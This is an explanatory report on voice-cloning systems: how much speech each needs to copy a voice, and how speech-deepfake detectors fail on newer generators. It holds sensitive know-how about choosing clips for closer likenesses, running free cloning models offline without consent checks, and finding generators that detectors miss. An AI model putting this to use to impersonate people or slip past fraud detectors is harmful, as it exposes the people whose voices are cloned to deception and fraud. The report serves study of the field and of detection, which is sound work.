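VALL-E 2 passed a test in which strangers compared short passages of read-aloud English. That is an achievement, but the test did not measure whether a cloned voice could fool the speaker's mother in a phone conversation.

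### Two laboratories hold back

Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 as a research project, with no plan to put it in a product or open it to the public. OpenAI had made a similar decision three months earlier about Voice Engine, which generates speech from text and a single 15-second sample.

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022, before Microsoft published VALL-E, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The public first heard it through preset voices. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company offered six of these to developers in November 2023, each made from a 15-second sample recorded by a professional voice actor. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to custom voices starting in late 2023. In March 2024, it announced that it would "preview but not widely release" the technology,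 citing the risk of misuse in an election year.

The partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let individual users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. It also thought any wide release should include a check that the speaker had knowingly enrolled and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. Short samples also have legitimate uses. In one early case, a young patient had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, and doctors at a Rhode Island health system recreated her voice from the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project.

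OpenAI published no similarity measurements with the announcement, so Voice Engine can't be placed on a scale with VALL-E.

### Systems that anyone can download

All those safeguards depended on OpenAI running the model on its own computers. In January 2026, 22 months after the announcement, Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3-TTS under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and use it commercially.

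Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, over 80 times as much as VALL-E had. It can clone a voice by using a speaker encoder to condense the enrollment audio into a list of numbers, as Google's system did. If it also has a transcript of that audio, it can instead continue the recording, as VALL-E does. Hu and colleagues say that continuing the recording better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

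Qwen3-TTS's developers report higher similarity scores than two commercial rivals in all ten languages. In English, the versions of Qwen3-TTS scored between 0.775 and 0.829, compared with 0.756 for the Chinese company MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The ElevenLabs model was an older one, Multilingual v2. The test set also has just two speakers per language, according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a report on another multilingual system. That is too few to show how well a system will clone other voices.

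In November 2026, the San Francisco company Zyphra published a broader comparison. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen systems on one new test of about 74,000 sentences, which includes clean read speech in 35 languages and recordings from everyday conditions in 20. A speaker-recognition model scored how closely each clone matched the enrollment audio, and scored a second real recording of the same person for reference.

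| System | Clean speech | Everyday recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 70.7 | 79.3 |
| VoxCPM2 (continuing the recording) | 86.2 | 77.8 |
| ZONOS3-Mini (speaker encoder) | 83.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B (continuing the recording) | 80.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-TTS 1.7B (speaker encoder) | 69.6 | 67.1 |

The scores are similarities multiplied by 100. On clean speech, nearly every system outscored the real recordings, presumably for the same reason VALL-E 2 did. On the everyday recordings, which are more informative, no system's average reached that of real speech, but the best came within two points.

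These averages are lower for Qwen3-TTS because the test includes many languages it doesn't officially support. On everyday English recordings, it scored 74.7, compared with 75.0 for ZONOS3-Mini and 76.3 for real speech.

Zyphra's own row may be inflated because, in the last stage of training, Clark and colleagues rewarded ZONOS3-Mini partly for its similarity score, computed with the same speaker-recognition model they later used for the test. That stage raised the everyday score from 74.0 to 77.3 and barely changed the clean one. Some of the 3.3 points may come from a closer likeness, and some from a better fit to that particular model. None of the scores come from listeners, and earlier work by Carbonneau and colleagues suggests that speaker-recognition models mostly miss the speaker's rhythm.

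Researchers haven't settled which way of using the recording is better. Qwen3-TTS did much better by continuing the recording than with its encoder, and *Confucius4-TTS* reports a small gain from doing the same, 0.700 to 0.715 in English. ZONOS3-Mini did much better with its encoder, scoring 81.2 across the whole test, against 69.8 by continuing the recording. Clark and colleagues still expect using the recording directly to work well in larger models, because it gives the model more information than an encoder's 192 numbers.

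Free models have also nearly caught up with paid ones. On a four-language subset of clean speech, the free ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1, compared with 82.9 for the September 2026 model from ElevenLabs and 85.0 for Cartesia, both paid services. The paid services made fewer mistakes with the words when the enrollment audio was messy. A speech recognition program got 5.0% of ZONOS3-Mini's words wrong, compared with 3.0% for ElevenLabs.

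### From the data center to the phone

ZONOS3-Mini has 886 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and uses only about 100 million of them at each step. Its predecessor from earlier in 2026 had 8 billion parameters. The new model scored higher for similarity but made slightly more word errors. Clark and colleagues compressed it to a 0.66-gigabyte file. It generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and an M3 MacBook Air, with the first sound arriving in under 0.8 seconds on the phone and under 0.45 seconds on the laptop.

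Building such a model, by contrast, took more resources over time. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 16 graphics processors, while Zyphra used 112 much newer ones and 6.1 million hours of speech.

Small size alone doesn't guarantee quality. Eren Gölge, a speech engineer, compared 12 small text-to-speech models on an ordinary processor, and wrote in *Machine Learns* (2026) that many sounded worse than expected. (Some of those may not clone voices at all.)

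Cloning models now cover more languages, and access to them has widened. Qwen3-TTS handles ten languages. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), published six months later, reports cloning tests in 16, including Thai, Malay and Tagalog. The download page for Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* lists 43 languages and the same permissive license as Qwen3-TTS.

The French company Mistral had let people download its earlier Voxtral voice models but kept Voxtral 3 on its own servers in October 2026 (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*). That limits who can use Voxtral 3 but doesn't restrict the models already in circulation. A consent check like Google's applies only to people who use Google's service, so someone running ZONOS3-Mini on a laptop doesn't have to pass one.

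The shortest clip a system accepts can be much shorter than the length that works well. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish system that accepts 3 to 30 seconds of speech, but its developers recommend 20 to 30. Background noise 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the model skip between 29% and 49% of the words, so a clip from a noisy street may be of little use however long it is.

The table below lists the main systems roughly by date, with rows from the same test kept together. Rows with the same letter come from one test with the same judges, so they can be compared directly. Other rows can be compared only roughly, by the gap between the clones and the real recordings. Ratings come from listeners, and scores come from speaker-recognition models.

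| System | Date | Stated length | Clones | Real recordings | Test set | Comparable rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 2018 | about 5 s | rating 3.28 | 4.67 | VCTK | none |
| YourTTS | 2022 | 3 s, as Microsoft tested it | rating 3.45 | 4.50 | LibriSpeech | A |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 s | rating 4.38 | 4.50 | LibriSpeech | A |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 s | rating 3.81 | 4.29 | VCTK | none |
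| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 s | no figure published with the announcement | – | – | none |
| VALL-E, retrained | June 2024 | 3 s | rating 4.32 | 4.47 | VCTK | B |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 3 s | rating 4.42 to 4.47 | 4.47 | VCTK | B |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | 3 s | score 74.7 | 76.3 | Zyphra's test, everyday English | C |
| ZONOS3-Mini | November 2026 | 5 to 10 s in its sample code | score 75.0 | 76.3 | Zyphra's test, everyday English | C |
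| ElevenLabs v4 | September 2026 | 10 s | score 82.9 | – | Zyphra's test, clean speech, four languages | D |
| ZONOS3-Mini | November 2026 | 5 to 10 s in its sample code | score 83.1 | – | Zyphra's test, clean speech, four languages | D |
| Alania-2 | November 2026 | 3 to 30 s | score 0.64 to 0.67, from 20 to 30 s | – | four speakers | none |

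## What a longer recording still adds

More speech from the target usually gives a closer copy, up to a point that ranges from about 3 seconds to more than 20, depending on the system. Researchers look for that point by changing only the length of the enrollment audio and keeping the system, speakers and sentences the same.

Jia and colleagues ran this experiment on Google's 2018 system with clips of 1 to 10 seconds. Listeners' similarity ratings rose from 2.85 at one second to 3.31 at three, then slipped to 3.18 at ten. A speaker verification program's equal error rate, which falls as clones get closer to the target voice, followed a similar pattern. It dropped from 17.3% at one second to 10.5% at five, then rose to 11.5% at ten. Two-second clips already gave most of the improvement.

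Two systems from 2026 also level off early. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, MVC, on 2 to 8 seconds of speech. Ratings rose by only 0.16 points in total, not much more than the margin of error, and flattened between 6 and 8 seconds. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) used a model that generates a video together with its soundtrack. Similarity scores rose until the recording reached 4 seconds, and hardly at all after that.

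Other systems keep improving with much longer recordings. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from one recording of each of 30 people. They compared every clone with a different recording of that person, so the standard of comparison was the same for every excerpt length. The similarity score rose by 0.05 to 0.07 each time the length doubled. Going from 3 seconds to 12 raised the score for 28 of the 30 speakers, and going to 24 raised it for all of them.

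However, the 3-second clones would probably have scored lower if the system had used only 3 seconds of speech. RSE-TTS also uses a conventional speaker encoder, and Ma and colleagues ran that encoder on the full 24 seconds every time, to isolate the effect of the new part of their system. The "3-second" clones therefore contained some information from the other 21 seconds. Without it, the benefit of a longer recording would probably have looked larger.

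The Turkish system in *Alania-2* improved with up to 20 or 30 seconds of enrollment audio and then got much worse. When a speech recognition program transcribed the system's output, it got 47% of the characters wrong with one minute of enrollment audio and 90% wrong with two minutes. That test used only four speakers.

| System | Likeness at each length | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system, 2018 | 1 s: 2.85; 2 s: 3.17; 3 s: 3.31; 5 s: 3.28; 10 s: 3.18 | similarity rating, 1 to 5 |
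| MVC, 2026 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 | similarity rating, 1 to 5 |
| RSE-TTS, 2026 | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 | similarity score |
| Alania-2, 2026 | 5 s: 0.56; 20 to 30 s: 0.64 to 0.67 | similarity score |

The rows show where each system levels off, not which system is best.

### Why the systems disagree

Much of the difference comes from how the recording reaches the part of the system that generates speech. Google's system computes a list of 256 numbers for each short, overlapping window of speech, with 11 windows in five seconds and 24 in ten. The generator receives only the average of these lists from the recording. More windows make the average steadier, but after a few seconds it barely changes. Jia and colleagues attributed the early plateau to how little information the list can hold. MVC also averages the recording into a single list,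 and it levels off at a similar length.

The generator in RSE-TTS also receives a fixed amount of information, however long the recording is, so a fixed size alone doesn't cause an early plateau. But it gets eight lists of 768 numbers, which a network computes from the whole recording together with its transcript. Ma and colleagues trained that network by having the system generate other sentences by the same person, so it learned to keep whatever helped with that. To check whether the eight lists contain anything that a conventional speaker encoder misses, they used each to predict a speaker-recognition model's output for another recording of the same person. The two did equally well alone, but together they did better for 58 of 63 speakers.

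Compression still loses some information about the voice. When the system could also continue the original recording, as VALL-E does, its similarity score on one English test rose from 0.595 to 0.667.

A system that reads the whole recording may still not benefit from a longer one. The model that Mikheev and colleagues adapted reads all of it but stopped improving at 4 seconds, probably because it was trained to copy speech samples lasting only 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Alania-2's breakdown may have a similar cause, since half of the real speech segments its developers collected were shorter than 9.9 seconds. It did even worse when it continued long recordings, skipping about half of every text when they lasted 20 seconds or more.

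The saturation length therefore depends partly on decisions the developers made, and a later version of the same system could have a different one.

### Length at fixed likeness in a real test

The VALL-E paper contains enough data to work out the measure defined earlier, the amount of speech a system needs to reach a chosen likeness. Wang and colleagues gave VALL-E and YourTTS 3, 5 and 10 seconds of speech from each of 108 VCTK speakers. YourTTS had an advantage because its training data included 97 of those speakers, so they also reported scores for the other 11 separately. The table shows the similarity scores.

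| Clips | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS, all 108 speakers | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| VALL-E, all 108 speakers | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| Real recordings, all 108 speakers | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |
| YourTTS, 11 speakers new to both | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.344 |
| VALL-E, 11 speakers new to both | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| Real recordings, 11 speakers new to both | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.586 |

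Suppose we ask for the likeness that VALL-E reaches with 3 seconds across all 108 speakers, so *q* = 0.382. YourTTS scores 0.377 with 5 seconds and 0.394 with 10, so it gets there somewhere in between. If the score rises in a straight line between those two points,

*n*\* = 5 + (10 − 5) × (0.382 − 0.377) / (0.394 − 0.377) ≈ 6.5 seconds

Scores usually rise more slowly as recordings get longer, so the true figure is probably a little lower. Either way, VALL-E needed about half as much speech as YourTTS to make an equally close copy.

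That ratio depends on how close a likeness we want. For a likeness score of 0.394, YourTTS needs the full 10 seconds and VALL-E about 3.6, a little over a third as much. For 0.42, VALL-E needs just under 5 seconds, while YourTTS doesn't reach that score with any length Wang and colleagues tried. For the 11 speakers new to both systems, YourTTS can't match VALL-E's 3-second score of 0.389 even with 10 seconds. Going from 3 to 10 seconds raised YourTTS's score by only 0.013, so it might never reach 0.389.

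Even the 6.5-second figure overstates how well YourTTS did. Wang and colleagues compared each clone with the enrollment audio, so the standard changed with the length of that audio. Real recordings of the same speakers also scored higher, rising from 0.546 at 3 seconds to 0.620 at 10. A fairer measure is the gap between the clones and the real recordings at each length. For YourTTS, that gap widened from 0.189 at 3 seconds to 0.226 at 10, so it never came as close to real speech as VALL-E did with 3 seconds, where the gap was 0.164.

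The same correction shrinks VALL-E's gains. Its score rose by 0.102 between 3 and 10 seconds, but the score for real recordings rose by 0.074, so the gap between them narrowed by only 0.028. For the 11 new speakers, the gap widened from 0.139 to 0.172, although 11 people are too few to be conclusive. VALL-E is therefore weaker evidence than RSE-TTS that a system can keep learning from a longer recording.

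### Which seconds matter

In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (October 2026), Turetzky and Adi avoided this problem and also varied the part of the recording that the system heard, which most studies leave to chance. They collected more than 1,500 English YouTube recordings and, from a 30-second stretch of each, cut ten clips of 3 seconds, six of 5 seconds and three of 10 seconds. They then had cloning systems use each clip to speak five new sentences, and compared the results with other speech by the same person in the same video.

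To see how much the choice of clip could matter, they tested the clips and, for each sentence, used the one that had given the closest likeness on the other four sentences. The table gives average similarity scores for 400 of the recordings.

| System | Random 3-second clip | 3-second clip picked by trial | Random 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.650 |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.620 | 0.622 |
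| F5-TTS | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.663 |

A longer clip helped all three systems by about 0.1, but picking the right 3 seconds achieved between 79% and 98% of that gain. So a system that accepts 3 seconds can make a closer copy of someone with half a minute of speech online than of someone with only 3 seconds, even if it uses only 3 seconds from each. The shortest accepted length doesn't reflect this difference in exposure.

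Clips that gave a close likeness on one system usually did so on the others. After Turetzky and Adi corrected for random variation in the output, the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But good clips are hard to recognize in advance. Picking the clip that a program rated most natural-sounding did not improve the likeness. Turetzky and Adi also trained a small network to choose clips from their audio, and its choices cut Qwen3-TTS's word errors by about a third but did not improve the likeness either.

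Each set of YouTube clips came from a single video, so the sound quality varied little, but quality matters more when it varies. In a second test, Turetzky and Adi added noise to some versions of clean audiobook clips. The program that rated naturalness picked the clean version 79% of the time, and using its picks instead of random ones raised the similarity score by 0.113. Noise can therefore reduce likeness by as much as 7 extra seconds of speech increases it, although the two tests used different recordings.

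Software that removes noise doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Zero-Shot TTS with Enhanced Audio Prompts*, Giraldo, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues (2026) cleaned up recordings made outside a studio before giving them to F5-TTS. The clones' naturalness, as estimated by a program, rose from 3.51 to 3.89 out of 5, but their similarity score fell from 0.35 to 0.28. The cleaning may have removed part of the voice, or only the sound of the room and microphone, which can also affect a similarity score. The clones' pitch was about as accurate as before, which fits the second explanation better. Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning helped with noisy recordings but could slightly hurt good ones.

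Clip length seemed to matter a great deal in these rougher recordings. When Giraldo and colleagues used the longest clip available for each speaker instead of the shortest, the average length rose only from 5.5 to 7.7 seconds, but F5-TTS's similarity score rose from 0.24 to 0.35. Another system, StyleTTS2, got 49% of words wrong with the short clips and 21% with the long ones. Some of the short clips may have been far below the average length, which would explain why about two extra seconds made such a large difference.

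### What a few seconds leave out

A short clip usually captures a person speaking in one way. Ma and colleagues used RSE-TTS to clone people from recordings of the same passage read normally, fast, slowly and in a high voice. The clones kept the manner of the recording when speaking new sentences. Clones made from slow readings took 13.4% longer than those made from normal readings, and clones made from high-pitched readings were about six semitones (half an octave) higher.

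A clone is more convincing when the speaker's tone in the clip suits the occasion. A cheerful voicemail greeting reveals little about how the speaker sounds when frightened. A system asked for a frightened version has to rely on how fear changes other people's voices, and fear may change this person's voice differently.

A few seconds of speech also contain only some of a language's sounds. In one audiobook narrator's recordings, clips averaged 2.8 seconds and about 7.5 words (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026, *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*). English has roughly 40 distinct sounds, and a clip that short is likely to miss many of them. The system fills in the rest from speakers who sound similar, which works well for a typical speaker but less well for someone with a lisp or an accent that was rare in the training data. None of the length experiments measured this directly, but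 both Google's system and VALL-E had trouble with such accents.

Habits of phrasing, such as where someone pauses or which words they stress, take even longer to show up. Jia and colleagues thought their clones had lost some of these habits. Carbonneau and colleagues showed that similarity scores mostly miss rhythm, so the scores can stop rising even though a longer recording could still improve the clone. A longer recording doesn't help a text-to-speech system choose words as the person would, because the scriptwriter chooses them.

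Speaker adaptation, which trains the model further on the person's speech, can use recordings that are too long for zero-shot cloning. *Alania-2* compared the two methods on four speakers, using one to five minutes of speech from each for adaptation. The average similarity score rose from 0.65 for zero-shot clones to 0.77 for adapted ones, but the adapted clones had slightly more word errors.

Adaptation raised the maximum likeness score. Zero-shot clones peaked at 0.67 in the length test, short of 0.70 at every length tested. With adaptation, one speaker's clone reached 0.72 from 78 seconds of speech, but the same speaker's clone scored only 0.68 when the system adapted to 580 seconds. The developers suspect that matching the conditions of the recording session mattered more than the amount of speech.

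Purwar and Choudhary found a similar pattern with hours of speech. They adapted a small text-to-speech model to six audiobook narrators, using 3.5 to 18.5 hours from each. Similarity to the narrator improved for all six. Sound quality, as estimated by a program on a five-point scale, rose by up to 0.42 for the three narrators with less than 4 hours each. For the three with more than 13 hours, it fell by up to 0.41 or stayed the same.

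Purwar and Choudhary think this happened because the smaller sets were more varied in loudness and sound quality, while the model trained on uniform recordings also learned their flaws. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the three larger sets came from a different collection, whose clips were about five times as long. It does show that training on hours of a person's speech can make a clone sound more like that person but be less pleasant to listen to.

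## Detectors tested on speech generators newer than themselves

Developers can train a detector only on speech from generators that already exist. New cloning systems appear every few months, so detectors are soon used on speech from generators that weren't in their training data. To measure how this affects detection, researchers have mostly taken detectors trained on fakes from 2019 and tested them on later ones.

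### How a detector works

Most current detectors have two parts. One turns the sound into a set of numbers, called features, and the other, a classifier, uses them to score how likely the clip is to be synthetic. Engineers used to design the features by hand. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, the most important hand-designed features in the field's history are about ten years old and still useful, probably because their designers had real speech in mind rather than any particular kind of fake.

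The best detectors now get their features from a large pretrained speech model. A popular choice, XLS-R, learned from 436,000 hours of unlabeled recordings in many languages, according to Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*. Nearly all of those recordings are presumably of people, so the model has a detailed picture of human speech before it meets any fakes. Developers then turn it into a detector:

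1. They collect clips of real and synthetic speech and label each one.
2. They run every clip through the pretrained model, which produces a list of numbers for each short slice of sound.
3. A small classifier, sometimes only a few layers deep, turns those numbers into a score.
4. They adjust the classifier, and often the pretrained model too, until the scores separate the real clips from the fakes. Many also train on copies with added noise, echo or compression, so that the detector doesn't depend on clean sound.

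The developers don't specify which differences the detector should use, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that early neural vocoders, which turn spectrograms into sound, misaligned the phases of the sound waves, and that some left faint high-frequency noise. Generators that predict audio codes, such as VALL-E, may leave small rounding errors because they represent sound with a fixed list of codes. Singh and colleagues say researchers still understand these newer traces poorly. One contest entry looked for two crude traces, stretches of total digital silence and frequency bands with no energy, which a forger could easily fill in.

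These traces come from the generator, not from the person it imitates, so a detector that has learned one generator's traces may miss another's entirely.

### The ASVspoof challenges

The best-known test of detectors is ASVspoof, a series of challenges in which organizers release labeled clips for training, then score each team's detector on clips the team hasn't seen. The series set out to protect automatic speaker verification (ASV). *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes the third edition, which drew 63 teams and covered synthetic, converted and replayed speech. The part on synthetic and converted speech used 19 generators, 13 of them in the final test. Its training clips became standard material for building detectors.

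The 2021 edition included a track for deepfakes in compressed audio. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) report in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* that the best entry's error fell for 42 days while the team tuned its system on practice clips. On day 43, the final test introduced new generators and new kinds of compression, and the error jumped above its first-day level. Detectors built on pretrained models did much better on the same clips. Mao and colleagues measured an EER of 2.85% for one trained only on the 2019 clips.

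The ASVspoof 5 challenge, held in 2024, was designed to be harder than earlier rounds. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the organizers gathered speech from far more people in more varied conditions, and had contributors make the fakes and test them on stand-in detectors. For the first time, some fakes were adversarial, meaning that attackers had altered the sound specifically to fool a detector. The training clips came from eight generators, the development clips, used for tuning, from eight more, and the final test clips from 16 attacks, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025).

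The results of one team, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, show how much the change of generators cost:

| System | EER, development clips | EER, final test |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 15.20% | 29.12% |
| Li and colleagues, challenge data only | 5.01% | 20.45% |
| Li and colleagues, outside data allowed | 3.94% | 9.36% |

The entry in the last row used both a pretrained speech model and about 500 hours of extra fake speech that the team generated, so its result can't be attributed to the pretrained model alone.

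Older generators can also be hard to detect. For the entry in the middle row, the two hardest attacks were an adversarial one and MaryTTS, a speech program from the early 2000s.

Contest data can also contain accidental clues about which clips are fake. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports that the real training clips in ASVspoof 5 were spread evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while the fakes clustered around 11 seconds. A detector could use length to score well in training, but this would not help it catch a cloned voice on the phone.

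### Errors by release year

Berisha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether detectors are falling behind. They sorted the errors of one detector, Wav2Vec-SCL, by the year each set of fakes came out. The detector combines XLS-R with a small classifier. Its developers trained it on the 2019 ASVspoof clips and on more fakes that they made by running real recordings through vocoders.

The data came from Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, who had collected fakes from 164 generators and nine sets of real speech. The real speech ranged from audiobooks to meetings, interviews and social media. Kwok and colleagues computed a separate EER for every pairing of a generator with a set of real speech. Berisha and colleagues then averaged these for each kind of speech *d* and year *y*:

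mean EER(*d*, *y*) = the average, over generators *m* from year *y*, of the average EER(*k*, *m*) over the real sets *k* of kind *d*

Errors were low for the fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024 with nearly every kind of real speech. They were highest with meetings, interviews and social media clips and lowest with read speech. The two other detectors that Kwok and colleagues tested showed the same rise.

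Berisha and colleagues plot the yearly averages without printing the numbers, but the tables from Kwok and colleagues allow a rough estimate for 2024. Across all 164 generators, the detector's EER averaged about 8%. Of these generators, 35 date from 2024. If the detector's EER on the other 129 averaged between 2% and 4%, its average on the 2024 group must have been between 22% and 30%. Even if the detector had made no errors on the older fakes, the 2024 average could not be much above 37%.

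But an attacker can choose a generator that is harder to detect than average. When Kwok and colleagues picked the hardest generator for each set of real speech, the same detector's EER averaged 64%. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real recordings, so reversing its verdicts would make it more accurate, though a user couldn't know that in advance.

The comparison between years has a serious weakness, because the year is the year of the dataset:

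| Year | Datasets (number of generators) | Generators in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 (13) | 13 |
| 2021 | ASVspoof 2021 (110), FakeAVCeleb (1) | 111 |
| 2022 | EmoFake (5) | 5 |
| 2024 | MLAAD (19), CodecFake (6), LlamaPartialSpoof (6), AV-Deepfake-1M (4) | 35 |

No dataset spans two years, so these data cannot separate the effect of a newer generator from the effect of a different dataset. Each dataset's builders choose their own source recordings, sampling rate and processing, and any of these could cause a detector to make mistakes. All but one of the 124 generators from 2019 and 2021 come from ASVspoof, the series that also supplied the detector's training clips. The low error in those years may therefore come partly from the detector having trained on clips from the same series. A dataset published in 2024 can also include older generators. LlamaPartialSpoof includes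 clips in which only part of the speech is fake, and these are hard to detect for reasons other than the generator's age.

Berisha and colleagues compared every year's fakes with the same real recordings, so changes in real speech can't explain the rise. The 2024 fakes come from four separate datasets, and Kwok and colleagues found much higher errors on most of them, so one team's odd choices are unlikely to be the cause.

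### The same speech through 21 generators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *AUDETER*, a dataset that avoids most of this problem. They used 21 generators to make matching fakes of every clip in four collections of real speech (celebrities, volunteers reading sentences, sessions of the US Congress and audiobooks). Eleven text-to-speech systems spoke the same words, and ten vocoders rebuilt the sound of the original recording. One team made all the fakes, so comparisons between generators don't depend on who built the dataset.

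They ran existing detectors on the result without retraining them. One was XLS-R with a classifier called SLS, which its developers had trained on the 2019 ASVspoof clips. The table shows its EER averaged over the four collections, using the years that Wang and colleagues give.

| Text-to-speech system | Year | Average EER |
|---|---|---|
| VITS | 2021 | 48% |
| YourTTS | 2022 | 11% |
| Bark | 2023 | 18% |
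| OpenVoice V2 | 2023 | 45% |
| XTTS v2 | 2024 | 13% |
| ChatTTS | 2024 | 18% |
| Fish-Speech | 2024 | 22% |
| Zonos | 2025 | 33% |
| CosyVoice | 2025 | 54% |
| Spark-TTS | 2025 | 62% |
| F5-TTS | 2025 | 66% |

The four systems from 2025 average 54%, and the seven older ones 25%. This supports the finding of Berisha and colleagues with the dataset held constant. But the rise isn't steady, since VITS, the oldest system, was harder for the detector than Zonos, and the three from 2024 were fairly easy. A system's release year roughly predicts how well it evades an old detector.

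The pattern is clearer for vocoders, at least through 2022. On the celebrity recordings, the detector's EER rose from 3% for MelGAN (2019) to 12% for HiFi-GAN (2020), 17% for UnivNet (2021) and 38% for BigVGAN (2022). It then fell to 23% for Vocos (2023) and rose to 31% for BigVSAN (2024). A vocoder keeps the speaker's voice, words and timing, so these differences come almost entirely from the traces each vocoder leaves.

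The choice of real recordings also made a large difference. One older detector, PC-DARTS, averaged 6% on text-to-speech fakes when the real speech came from Congress and 72% when it came from celebrities. It was probably reacting partly to the sound of the Congress recordings, so the 6% is a poor measure of how well it detects fakes.

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors work, because they use the best threshold for each test, and that threshold changes from test to test. Kwok and colleagues found that switching from one set of clips to another moved the best threshold from −3.78 to 1.95.

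Retraining the detector on fakes from AUDETER cut its average error on that dataset from 36% to below 1%, so the newer speech contains traces that a detector can learn.

### New generators and unfamiliar ones

An old detector could fail on a new generator because the new speech is closer to real speech, or only because the generator leaves traces that differ from those the detector was trained on. *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) cites a study that separated the two explanations, calling them hardness and difference, and concluded that detectors are fitted too closely to the traces of particular generators.

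In *TWINSHIFT*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment that shows how much unfamiliar generators and speakers can affect detectors. They trained four detectors only on fakes from F5-TTS, then tested them on fakes from F5-TTS and another cloning system, HierSpeech++. Some test clips used speakers from the training data and others used new speakers. The table shows the average EER.

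| Generator | Speakers from the training data | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++ | 39.6% | 54.8% |

HierSpeech++ came out in 2023, about a year before F5-TTS, so these detectors failed on a generator older than the one they were trained on. In the larger benchmark, detectors trained on HierSpeech++ did no better on F5-TTS, with EERs between 48% and 52%, although the real recordings changed there as well. All four were small networks without a pretrained speech model, and each was trained on only one generator, so they were probably more fragile than commercial detectors.

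Mao and colleagues also tested pretrained detectors. They ran eight, all trained on the 2019 ASVspoof clips, against 17 generators one at a time. The real speech came from audiobook recordings of 39 people. The table shows five of the text-to-speech systems, of which only YourTTS and MaskGCT cloned the original speaker.

| Generator | Similarity score | EER, XLS-R with SLS | Lowest EER of the eight detectors |
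|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 0.665 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Grad-TTS | 0.715 | 44.3% | 2.3% |
| Matcha-TTS | 0.710 | 48.4% | 24.3% |
| YourTTS | 0.919 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| MaskGCT | 0.957 | 24.9% | 24.9% |

The last column overstates how well detection would work in practice, because it shows the best detector for each generator, chosen after the fact. Someone defending a phone line has to choose a detector beforehand, and none did well on all five generators. XLS-R with SLS was the best of the eight detectors on three generators and close to guessing on the other two.

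The broadest test is Deepfake-Eval-2024, which uses fakes that people circulated in 2024, gathered from social media and detection websites. Singh and colleagues report that it has 56.5 hours of audio, and that its audio, video and images together cover 52 languages. They say the AUC of leading audio detectors was about 50% lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 0.5 is guessing, and a nearly perfect detector would have dropped to about that level. The clips differ from older benchmarks in language and sound quality as well as in how people made them, so newer generators can't be the whole explanation. Singh and colleagues work for a company that sells a detector, so they have an interest in showing that its rivals fail.

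Detectors still struggled with new generators in 2026. *AT-ADD* (2026), the summary of a challenge whose strongest entries relied on pretrained speech models, lists unseen generators among the main reasons its speech track was difficult.

### Does a shorter recording make a clone harder to detect?

Cloning systems now make closer copies from the same few seconds of speech, and detectors from 2019 do worse on recent systems. It doesn't follow that the first trend caused the second, or that a clone made from three seconds of speech is harder to detect than one made from thirty.

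No published experiment appears to have varied the length of the enrollment audio and measured a detector's error. The studies that varied the length judged the clones with listeners, speaker-recognition models or speech recognition software. Jia and colleagues reported an equal error rate at each length, but for a speaker verification program, not a detector.

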